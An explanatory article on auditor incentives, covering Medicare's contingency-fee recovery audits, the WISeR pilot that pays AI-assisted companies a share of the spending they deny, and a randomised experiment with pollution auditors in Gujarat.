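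The savings are less certain than the narrow range of $24 to $29 makes them look. Almost half of the estimated fall in inpatient payments comes from 2014 and 2015, when the yearly estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Shi also puts the saving across all hospitals at $9.28 billion over five years, but this assumes that hospitals everywhere respond like those near the boundaries, which are smaller and more rural than average.

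The decline in short stays is a firmer result. They were still more than 2% lower in 2014 and 2015, although CMS had halted most of the audits by then. Hospitals may have kept their new procedures or expected the audits to resume.

### What hospitals spent

Compliance cost each hospital an estimated $455,000, about a fifth of what Medicare saved. Administrative costs rose by 1.5% in 2011, and the estimates for later years are smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Auditors were still sending many record requests in 2012 and 2013, so costs should have stayed high if paperwork had been the main expense. Shi concludes that hospitals mostly paid for one-off items such as software, consultants and training.

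That conclusion fits teaching hospitals less well. Averaged over 2011 to 2015, their administrative costs rose by about two percentage points more than those of other hospitals. Some may have been paying staff to fight denials, as the three teaching hospitals in the earlier study of appeals did.

Some of the money went on software that checks a patient's record against insurers' coverage rules while staff decide whether to admit the patient. In 2010, 59% of hospitals already had it. The extra percentage point of audits made a hospital 2.2 points more likely to be installing or upgrading it in 2012. The full drop in admissions took about two years, whereas crackdowns on Medicare fraud have cut spending almost at once. Shi takes the delay as a sign that many unneeded admissions had been mistakes, which hospitals had little reason to correct while Medicare kept paying for them.

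### Patients who arrived around midnight

Fewer admissions are an improvement only if the patients didn't need them. Hospitals that admit fewer people have a different mix of patients, which makes it hard to compare health across hospitals, so Shi used the two-midnight rule of 2013. To meet the rule, a patient's stay has to pass two midnights, counted from arrival. Someone who reaches the emergency department at 11 p.m. passes the second midnight after 25 hours, while someone who arrives at 1 a.m. has to stay for 47. Patients who arrive after midnight are therefore less likely to meet the rule, and a hospital that admits them is more likely to lose the payment.

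Shi studied about 1.25 million visits by Medicare patients who came to Florida emergency departments between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. from 2010 to 2015. Florida was the only state whose public data gave the hour of arrival for all such patients. People who arrive after midnight tend to be somewhat sicker, so Shi measured how the gap between those arriving before and after midnight changed once the rule took effect. Hospitals did not appear to backdate arrival times, and there was no change among patients without Medicare, whom the rule does not cover.

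After the rule, the share of the late group admitted fell by 0.7 percentage points, from 42%. The share under observation rose by the same amount, and the share sent home did not change. Observation is an outpatient status in which a patient stays in hospital, usually for less than 48 hours, while a doctor decides whether to admit them. Return visits to any Florida hospital within 30 days rose by 0.1 points, well within the margin of error.

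This average is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. The margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points either way, and only 0.7% of patients changed status, so more than half of them could have made an extra return visit without the result becoming statistically significant. Patients of middling severity are a better test because their admissions fell by five percentage points, or about a quarter. Shi found no significant rise in return visits among them either. The Florida data do not record deaths.

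There may also have been little harm to find, because the care barely changed. Patients often can't tell observation from a short inpatient stay, and hospitals' charges for the late group did not fall. The Medicare official Sean Cavanaugh testified to the Senate that most improper payments for short stays were for necessary care that the hospital should have billed as outpatient (Cavanaugh (2015), in *Medicare Payment Policy on Short Hospital Stays*). Patients could still lose money in a way that data on return visits would not show. Medicare covers a later stay in a nursing facility only after three days as an inpatient, and days under observation don't count.

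Observation stays also affect the estimate of savings, because Shi measured deterred spending by the fall in inpatient payments. Medicare pays two to three times as much for an inpatient stay as for observation of a similar patient. If every deterred admission had become an observation stay, the $24 return would fall to between $13 and $17. That would still be a large return, but it would come from Medicare paying less for much the same care.

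### What the study can say about the fee

Shi treats the late arrivals as patients with a higher risk of a recovery audit. But recovery auditors were barred from these reviews for most of the period after the rule took effect. Congress extended CMS's ban in the *Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014*, except where there was evidence of fraud, gaming or similar abuse. According to Cavanaugh, the contractors who took over the reviews, and who earned no share of recoveries, checked prepayment samples of 10 claims at most hospitals and 25 at large ones. The midnight comparison therefore shows how hospitals responded to a clearer rule with light enforcement, and provides little evidence about contingency fees.

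The evidence on how the recovery audits affected patients' health comes from another comparison of hospitals near the regional boundaries. Shi found no increase in deaths or return visits within 30 days of an emergency visit at the more heavily audited hospitals, but calls the result suggestive because Medicare's records identify emergency visits unreliably. More auditing did not lead to more closures of rural hospitals.

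The results support the claim that auditors on a contingency fee can reduce hospital admissions without measurable harm to patients, but they do not show that the fee was necessary. All four firms worked for a percentage, so Shi compared more auditing with less, and hospitals might have responded the same way to the same audits by salaried staff. The fee may have made so many audits possible, since CMS could pay for them out of recoveries. Shi suggests that the less active firms might have agreed to lower percentages, but each firm's rate was confidential, so Shi could not test whether a higher fee led to more audits.

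The study does not measure wrong denials either, and deterrence can hide them. A hospital that expects an auditor to deny a certain kind of admission has reason to avoid it, even if the denial would be wrong. Medicare then saves money, nobody appeals, and the saving looks the same as one from avoiding an unneeded admission. Some evidence suggests that hospitals cut back in the right places. Admissions fell more for the 20 groups of diagnoses in which a separate Medicare programme, which samples claims at random and does not involve the recovery auditors, found the largest payment errors. But the software that guided many of these decisions checks whether admissions meet insurers' rules, and a patient who does not meet them can still benefit from admission.

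### How much auditing the fee buys

The auditor is paid a share of the money it reclaims, so it earns nothing when audits deter future admissions. In Shi's estimates, the extra audits saved Medicare at least $2.08 million per hospital and earned the auditor $88,000, about 4% of that amount. An auditor deciding whether to open another file will compare its own cost with the share it expects to earn, and will ignore the effect on future admissions.

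Suppose a review costs the firm $300 and its fee is 12% of what it recovers. The firm needs an expected recovery of at least $2,500 to break even. If Medicare did the review itself at the same cost, it would break even at $300, or at about $85 if each dollar recovered also deterred $2.60 of spending, the lower of Shi's two ratios. The firm will therefore skip many files that would be worth Medicare's money to check. This is only a rough guide, because hospitals respond to the general risk of an audit, which one more review hardly changes.

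CMS could not sensibly close the gap by paying auditors a higher percentage. To give an auditor the full value of deterrence at that ratio, it would have to pay about $3.60 for every dollar recovered. The auditor would earn the same rate on wrong denials that nobody appeals, collecting more than three times the value of each claim.

Deterrence can even cost the auditor money. Each recovery auditor has a region to itself, and Buechel and Muehlheusser's model predicts that a monitor in that position will hold back. The auditors showed little sign of this in 2011 and 2012, perhaps because their contracts were temporary and a firm that spared a hospital might only have left the findings to its successor. After 2012, audit rates fell in the regions that had started with high rates and kept rising in the others. This pattern is consistent with auditors running out of profitable claims but does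 not prove that they did.

Auditors also did not have to weigh hospitals' compliance costs, or the harm from a wrong denial, against their fee, which encourages too much auditing. Hospitals spent about $5 on compliance for every dollar the auditors earned. Most of what Medicare saved was income that hospitals lost. In an earlier draft, Shi (2022) counted both the lost income and the compliance costs against the audits and still judged them worthwhile in the medium to long run, assuming they had no effect on patients' health.

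An auditor on a percentage fee can therefore do too little auditing overall and still pursue too many weak cases that pay well. CMS's limits on record requests help only with the weak cases, because they give auditors no reason to open files that are unlikely to earn a fee. To get those files checked, CMS would have to pay for the review whether or not the auditor finds an error.

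## WISeR: AI companies paid a share of the Medicare spending they block

Recovery auditors reclaim money that Medicare has already spent. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot that pays companies for preventing spending, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover a treatment, usually before the patient has it, and they earn money only when they refuse coverage.

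Prior authorization requires a doctor to get an insurer's approval before treating a patient. Private insurers use it routinely but traditional Medicare rarely does, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). WISeR introduced it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company reviewing the requests in each state. The services include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In Washington, more than 18,600 people used these services through traditional Medicare in 2024, according to the office of Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic critic of the pilot.

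CMS argues that paying doctors a fee for each service, as Medicare usually does, encourages them to provide care that patients don't need. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. WISeR counters the doctors' incentive by paying companies more when they refuse to approve services.

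### From a request to an appeal

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor's office can send a request, with the patient's records, to the company or to the regional contractor that pays Medicare claims, which forwards it to the company. The company first checks that the pilot covers the service, the doctor and the patient. If any of these isn't covered, or if details such as the patient's Medicare number are missing, the company dismisses the request without considering whether the patient needs the injection, and earns nothing for doing so.

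Software and clinicians then compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules, which WISeR did not change. CMS requires a clinician to review a request before the company refuses it, but not before the company approves it. The company may also refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient documents. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval is valid for 120 days. To bill for the injection, the doctor also needs a tracking number, which Medicare's claims system takes 24 to 36 hours to create.

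After a refusal, the doctor can correct the request and resend it as often as necessary, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. The same company decides each time. The doctor can also give the injection anyway and bill for it, but Medicare will automatically deny the claim. The doctor or patient can then appeal through the usual Medicare stages. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points out that nobody can appeal until the doctor has provided the service and submitted the claim.

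Doctors can also skip prior authorization. The contractor then holds the bill while the company asks for the patient's records, which the doctor has 45 days to send. Medicare denies the claim if the records never arrive or the company finds that the treatment did not meet the coverage rules. Emergency care is exempt from both kinds of review.

Unlike a recovery auditor, a WISeR company has to decide every request it receives, so it will rarely miss a violation because it didn't open the file. But if it wrongly refuses a request, the patient may go without the treatment, whereas a recovery audit takes place after the patient has been treated.

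### What a refusal pays

For each refusal that qualifies, CMS pays the company

payment = B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q.

B is the regional benchmark, CMS's estimate of the spending the refusal prevented. CMS normally averages what Medicare paid for the whole visit, including most other items billed for the same day, across the previous 12 months of paid claims for the service in that state. The average excludes the patient's share of the cost. D is a discount for savings Medicare would have made without the pilot. It equals the share of claims for the service that were denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025. Q is a quality multiplier of 100%, 95% or 90%.

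For a procedure with a benchmark of $2,000, a 5% discount reduces the benchmark to $1,900, and the company's 25% share of that is $475. The company receives $451.25 with the middle quality score and $427.50 with the lowest. If the doctor skipped prior authorization, CMS makes the same calculation from the amount it would have paid on the actual claim.

The 25% rate is well above the roughly 14% that recovery auditors received in fiscal 2022, and higher than some press reports suggest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation said the companies could receive as much as 20% of the savings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. CMS revised its guide in December 2025 to reflect an amendment to the companies' participation agreements, so the 20% figure may describe the original terms. It could also be the share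 left after the discount, but that would require a 20% discount for a company with a top quality score. The guide gives only the 25% rate, although the participation agreement takes precedence if the two differ.

A company's income from refusals also has to cover the cost of processing the requests it approves. If an average request costs $50 to process, the company needs payable refusals on more than 10% of requests to break even when the benchmark is $2,000, and on 42% when the benchmark is $500. An accurate company could therefore lose money in a state where doctors mostly ask for care that Medicare covers. Unlike a recovery auditor, the company cannot look for more promising cases.

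The benchmark also overstates Medicare's savings when a patient gets another treatment instead. For example, a patient refused an injection may get physiotherapy that Medicare pays for, and the formula doesn't subtract that cost.

### What a wrong refusal is worth

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. A clinician reviews every refusal. A company receives one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits. It receives nothing if a resubmission or an appeal reverses the refusal, and CMS recovers any payment it has already made. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and reduces their pay for poor accuracy or late answers.

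If a refusal is reversed, the company loses its payment (a clawback) but owes no further penalty, so P is zero in the earlier threshold formula. A company that wrongly refuses the $2,000 procedure keeps $475 unless the decision is reversed. Appeals are unlikely to correct many of these refusals, because the doctor has to provide the treatment before appealing and may never be paid for it. A doctor might take that risk for an injection, but probably not for an expensive implant.

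Resubmission is a better check because it avoids that risk and the company pays to review the request again. CMS argues that this gives companies a reason to decide correctly the first time, but whether it does depends on the price of the service. Suppose a refusal costs the company $50 more than an approval, for the clinician's time, and each resubmission costs another $50. Suppose also that doctors resubmit some of the wrongly refused requests once each, and the company then approves them. The table shows the company's average gain from a wrong refusal, assuming a 5% discount and a top quality score.

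| Benchmark | Payment if the refusal stands | Gain if 40% are reversed | Gain if 60% are reversed | Gain if 80% are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $119 | $1 | −$33 | −$66 |
| $2,000 | $475 | $215 | $110 | $5 |
| $10,000 | $2,375 | $1,355 | $870 | $385 |

On these assumptions, resubmissions deter wrong refusals of cheap services but not expensive ones. For the $10,000 service, doctors would have to get about 96% of wrong refusals reversed before the company lost money on them. Another assumption in the table is that the company approves a corrected request, even though it loses its payment by doing so. The first reviewer with no stake in the refusal is the contractor that hears an appeal.

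The guide counts a request as a resubmission only if the same doctor sends it within 120 days of the first decision, which leaves two further gaps. If the patient finds another doctor and the company approves that doctor's request, the company can still qualify for payment on the first refusal, even though Medicare ends up paying for the treatment. If the first doctor asks again after the 120 days, CMS treats this as a new request, so a second refusal can earn the company a second payment for the same patient and service.

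CMS's audits could make up for the weakness of the clawback, because they do not depend on a doctor resubmitting or appealing. But the quality score has little effect on pay. A company that earns at least 85% of the available points receives full payment, one with 60% to 84% loses 5%, and one below 60% loses 10%. Even with the lowest score, a company earns $427.50 for wrongly refusing the $2,000 procedure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, has pointed out how small these reductions are.

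A company with 10,000 payable refusals at $475 each earns $4.75 million with a top score and $4.275 million with the worst. It could make up the difference with about 11% more refusals. One more wrong refusal reduces its pay only if the score drops below 85% or 60%, and once a company is below 60%, a lower score doesn't reduce its pay any further. The recovery auditors' accuracy bonus is a stronger deterrent because it changes with each point.

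CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payment altogether or remove a company from the pilot. The risk of losing several years' business may matter more to a company than a 10% cut, but CMS first has to notice the wrong refusals and decide to act.

The value of the clinicians' review is harder to estimate. Clinicians have professional duties and can overrule the software, but they work for a company that earns nothing from an approval. EFF also cites research finding that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. The protection clinicians give depends on how long they spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

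CMS has also arranged for companies to exempt doctors with good records, starting in July 2026. A doctor qualifies after making at least 10 requests in an assessment period if the company approves 90% or more of them. Exemptions reduce paperwork for everyone, and the company loses little income by exempting a doctor it seldom refuses. But the company's decisions determine who qualifies. If it wrongly refuses two of a doctor's 10 requests, that doctor stays in the scheme, and the company can be paid for refusing more of the doctor's requests. A company may set the approval threshold below 90% but not above it, so it cannot openly keep doctors from qualifying by raising the threshold.

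### Refusals in the first months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 and has since published contracts, status reports, complaints and letters from the pilot. In the pilot's first three months, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved in Washington, the state it reviews.

These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong. Virtix's decisions could all be correct if most requests broke the coverage rules or lacked required documents, which is plausible when doctors are learning a new procedure. Some doctors will have resubmitted and got approval later. CMS can't settle a quarter's payments until at least 120 days after the quarter ends, although it may advance half the expected amount, so many early refusals may never have earned the companies anything.

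CMS was still worried enough to write to Virtix on 17 March. The agency cited blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the pilot's guidance, according to Hanson (2026), *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. A blank letter makes a wrong refusal more likely to stand, because the doctor can't tell what to correct. Whatever the reason for the blank letter, Virtix benefits from it unless CMS intervenes.

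By contrast, Ohio's company, Innovaccer, planned to approve every request until its software was ready. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that the software was incomplete and not fully tested and that, since CMS would not delay, "auto-affirming is the only path available". The plan would have avoided wrong refusals but let every improper request through. Innovaccer would also have earned nothing from prior authorization in the meantime, so the pay rule can hardly have motivated the decision.

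Later figures for Ohio also differ widely from Virtix's. In slides for the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model*, Innovaccer reported 45,000 cases since May 2026. It dismissed about 22% of them and approved about 80%. These add up to more than 100%, so the 80% must be a share of a smaller group, probably the requests Innovaccer decided. Its refusal rate would then be around 20%, compared with more than 50% for Virtix in the first quarter.

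Both companies work under the same 25% rate, so something else explains much of this difference. The mix of services may differ between the two states, doctors may have sent better records by the summer, and the companies may read the coverage rules differently. Since all six companies have the same incentive, comparing them cannot show what would happen without it. CMS could have tested this by paying some of them a flat fee per request.

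### Failures of the launch and effects of the pay

Many of the complaints in the records concern delays. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Later that month, CMS wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer's online portal, due on 5 January, was still not working when an extended deadline passed a month later, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. One status report mentions a request that went unanswered for 83 days.

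A rushed start explains most of this better than the pay rule does. CMS announced the pilot only six months before it began, and companies, contractors and doctors all had to connect new systems. Companies earn nothing from unanswered requests, and late answers lower their quality scores. Ohio doctors complained of long waits in March, when Innovaccer was still building software and had planned to approve every request. One doctor had waited more than six weeks for tracking numbers, which come from Medicare's own claims system.

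The pay rule may still have made the delays worse. A company earns nothing from an approval, whether it takes one day or 30, so it gains little by hiring enough staff to approve requests promptly, apart from avoiding a quality-based pay cut of up to 10% and pressure from CMS. A fee for each on-time decision would have given it more reason to clear the backlog, but would also have encouraged hasty decisions.

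Whatever the cause, the delays affect patients. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that treatments that used to take about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. The University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections because of the pilot, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Ohio doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. Most of this evidence comes from hospitals and doctors who lose time and income under the pilot, and people with bad experiences are more likely to fill in a feedback form. It is therefore better evidence of the kinds of harm than of how common they are.

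If the fee is causing wrong refusals, they should persist once the software works and the backlog is cleared. They should also be more common for expensive services than for cheap ones with equally clear records. CMS requires companies to report how often they reverse themselves on resubmission, but a low reversal rate could mean either that the refusals were accurate or that doctors gave up. To tell which, an independent clinician would have to reread a random sample of requests, including approved ones. CMS says its audits verify "determinations", a term that covers both approvals and refusals.

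### Contractors paid for the cost of reviewing

Medicare's regional contractors already ran prior authorization for a few services. CMS pays them for the cost of reviewing claims, as the Government Accountability Office explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). They therefore have no financial interest in refusing requests, but they also have less reason than a WISeR company to look hard for violations or keep costs down.

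Spending fell under this arrangement as well. Medicare paid $51 million in the second half of 2019 for a group of hospital outpatient procedures that included eyelid surgery, nose reshaping and vein treatments. In the second half of 2023, after introducing prior authorization, it paid $35 million, 31% less. CMS says accuracy remained high. An evaluation of prior authorization for regular, non-emergency ambulance trips found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

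A fall in spending under WISeR would therefore not prove that the fee was needed, or that it caused wrong refusals. But the comparison is rough. Some of the earlier procedures are often cosmetic, and it may be easier to judge from a file whether Medicare should pay for eyelid surgery than whether a patient's back pain justifies another injection. The ambulance evaluation covered transport rather than treatment. The outpatient figures compare two periods four years apart, with the pandemic in between, so prior authorization may explain only part of the drop.

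Approval rates would be no easier to compare. A contractor that approves 80% of eyelid operations and a company that approves 50% of spinal injections could be equally accurate if the injection requests were weaker. A fair test would have contractors and companies review the same requests without seeing each other's decisions.

### How much care patients missed

The first estimate of the pilot's effect on treatment appeared in November 2026, in a research letter in the medical journal JAMA by Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues. They used a large database of electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country from January 2024 to June 2026, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states had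 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and use of the other targeted services combined was nearly 20% lower.

The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed, as would happen if many of the missing treatments were only delayed, or if doctors learned to write requests that the companies would approve. Doctors may also have moved treatments up to December 2025 to avoid the new rules, which would have made the early drop look larger. Six months is too short to see clearly whether refusals have a lasting effect after these temporary effects fade.

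The estimate includes treatments that companies refused, those still awaiting an answer and those that doctors decided not to request. A company earns 25% of a benchmark when it refuses a request, but nothing when a doctor stops asking. As with the recovery audits, Medicare may save a good deal of money without paying any reviewer a fee for it. Results for each state could help separate the causes. For instance, if Innovaccer approved everything at first, an early fall in Ohio could not have come from its refusals.

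Some of the missing care may also have moved to other states. An Oklahoma cattle farmer told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for future treatment to avoid the approval process. If many patients did this, Medicare would save less than the drop in the pilot states suggests.

Neprash said that the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". This matters more than the size of the drop, because the pilot spared patients a procedure and saved Medicare money if they did not need the injections, but wrongly refused or delayed their care if they did. Records of later pain, opioid prescriptions and surgery could help settle the question, as could a review of the refused requests. Barnett also raised the possibility that prior authorization creates a great deal of extra work while changing relatively little about who gets care.

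### The companies' defence and the votes in Congress

CMS pays the companies for any refusal that nobody reverses. It maintains that they profit only from refusing care that Medicare was never supposed to cover. The rule should work that way, but whether it does depends on how many wrong refusals are caught by clinicians' reviews, resubmissions and audits. The agency has at least shown that it will act, sending letters to confront four of the six companies within three months of the launch. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

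The companies mostly blamed the launch. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others, and that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical decisions. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* argues that prior authorization, done well, protects patients and helps keep Medicare affordable, and that Virtix can do the work quickly and accurately. This general defence does not explain why Virtix refused more than half of its early requests.

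In May 2026 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the notice establishing WISeR was legally a rule, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO found that the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether Medicare paid their claims, rejecting the health department's argument that the notice was only guidance. The decision did not consider whether the companies' pay leads to wrong refusals.

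It did give opponents a way to force a vote, because Congress can use a special procedure to overturn a new rule. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution by the Democrat Ron Wyden to repeal the pilot. Some Republicans have opposed the pilot too. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

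The temporary law expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could attach a ban to its replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Unless Congress acts, the pilot can continue until the end of 2031, and CMS may add companies, states and services. The agency listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the possible additions in a June 2025 planning document. Under the present formula, a company would earn more from wrongly refusing an expensive cancer treatment than from wrongly refusing a steroid injection, and the cancer patient would have less time to get the decision reversed.

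## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: fixed fees and pay for accuracy

A WISeR company earns more when it refuses a request. Most outside auditors instead have more reason to miss violations than to invent them, because the firm they inspect chooses them, pays them and can replace them the next year. Accountants who audit companies and credit-rating agencies work this way, and auditors of AI developers would too if the developers picked them.

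In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. They took the choice of auditor away from the factories, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

### Auditors who depended on the factories

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the board did not trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

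Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. In a report to the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back on audits because they could not do accurate ones at a profit.

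An earlier draft of the paper, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), models the bargain between plant and auditor. Let V be the value of the future business an auditor loses if the board strikes them off, q the chance that the board discovers a false report, and L the value of the extra business that comes from a reputation for leniency. A plant has to pay the auditor q·V − L more for a false report than for an honest one.

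Suppose V is 100,000 rupees and L is 10,000. If q is 5%, a false report costs the plant 5,000 rupees less than an honest one. If q rises to 20%, a false report costs 10,000 rupees more than an honest one, and if leniency also stops bringing in business, it costs 20,000 more. The plant then buys the false report, cleans up or pays the fine, whichever is cheapest.

### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 plants that the researchers found to be subject to audits by private firms in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

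Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the average cost of doing the work properly. Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges audited a different class of factory and did not compete with the auditors they checked.

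In the first year, auditors knew about these second measurements but earned the same fee whatever the results. In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee remained 45,000.

### Readings just below the limit

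Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took second measurements at plants that had hired their own auditors, who did not know that anyone would check their readings. The researchers could therefore compare two readings of the same pollutant at the same place in both groups.

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

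| | Plants hired the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, second measurements | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, auditors' readings | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, second measurements | 56% | 62% |

The last two rows combine the study's regression estimates.

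The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could reach. Auditors probably chose figures just under the limit because a very low reading from a dirty plant would have looked suspicious. They also reported such figures for some plants that were much cleaner, presumably because inventing a passing figure cost less than taking a sample.

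Advance notice of audits can't explain much of the gap between the auditors' readings and the college's. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters for the day, which would make an honest auditor's reading lower than the college's. But plants in the reformed system also knew the dates, and their auditors reported far more violations.

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher for auditors hired by the plants than for the colleges. Since 44% of the colleges' readings exceeded a limit, these auditors must have reported at least 65% of the violations as within the limit.

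### Fewer false reports and less pollution

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31 points. Some false reports remained, as the particulate readings in the table show. These figures are differences between averages, in which a wrong flag cancels out a missed violation, so they don't give a separate rate for each error. But auditors in the reformed system still reported slightly more compliance than the colleges found, so the reform did not leave them biased towards flagging violations.

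The difference in reporting came mainly from the auditors' working conditions, not from more honest firms choosing to join. Duflo and colleagues tested this by looking at firms that worked under both systems at once, as 15 of the 34 did in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed system.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with a confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. A few extremely dirty plants raise the estimate, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

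The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, which could cut it a great deal and still break the law. Duflo and colleagues report that biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, averaged about 150 milligrams per litre in the reformed group and 300 in the other. The limit for plants that discharge without further treatment is 30.

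The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because accurate reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in over 70% of cases.

In a parallel trial, the team raised the number of government inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per plant a year. The board cited these plants more than twice as often, but their pollution fell by only about 0.10 standard deviations, a drop that could be due to chance. The estimates from the two trials are too imprecise to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

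### How pay for accuracy differs from pay per finding

Suppose a client checks a random share c of all decisions, including passes, and pays a bonus b for each one that proves correct. If the reviewer thinks a violation has probability p, flagging earns c·p·b on average and passing earns c·(1 − p)·b. If a flag costs k more to make than a pass, the reviewer should flag when

c·b·(2p − 1) > k.

When k is zero, the threshold is 0.5 regardless of the bonus. When c is 20%, b is 500 and k is 10, the threshold is 0.55. Under a fee of 100 per finding with a clawback, a reviewer with the same costs did best by flagging everything.

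The client can also choose a different threshold. If it deducts four times as much for a missed violation as for a wrong flag, a reviewer with no extra costs will flag anything more than 20% likely to be a violation. The deductions only need to be proportional to the harm each error does, and they work even if nobody appeals. But the client must check passes as well as flags, and Medicare's independent checker of recovery auditors doesn't check passes.

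Paying the same for every correct decision works badly when violations are rare. In the example at the start, 50 of the 1,000 cases were violations. An idle reviewer who passes everything without opening a file decides 950 cases correctly, compared with 976 for the careful reviewer and 903 for the eager one. If the client instead deducts 10 points for each missed violation and one for each wrong flag, the idle reviewer loses 500 points, the eager one 115 and the careful one 69.

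Gujarat's auditors had less opportunity to profit from guessing, because violations were common and the bonus depended on how accurately they measured each pollutant, not just on whether they correctly reported it as over the limit. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. They averaged these scores for water and air separately, then averaged the two. A score of zero was perfect, so exaggerating pollution could reduce an auditor's bonus as much as hiding it.

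In the formula as printed in the paper, however, errors in opposite directions cancel out. An auditor who reported one pollutant much too high and another much too low could still score close to zero. The formula therefore punished consistent bias, the main problem in Gujarat, more reliably than careless work. Because auditors were ranked against each other, half would earn the top rate even if all were inaccurate, although each could still gain by being more accurate than the others.

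The bonus was powerful because an auditor's score set the fee for all of their audits under the reformed system. If the score had affected only the fee for the plant in question, a false report would have put at most 17,500 rupees at risk. With a 20% chance of a check, the expected loss would have been 3,500 rupees, and a plant could easily have bribed the auditor with more than that. An auditor with 10 plants would lose 175,000 rupees by falling from the top rate to the bottom. If one bad result were enough to cause that fall, the expected loss from a false report would be 35,000 rupees, more than plants usually paid for a whole audit.

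### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central fee and the second measurements together because the sample was too small to test them separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still make up the readings, and a plant that chose its own auditor could still reward leniency with another contract.

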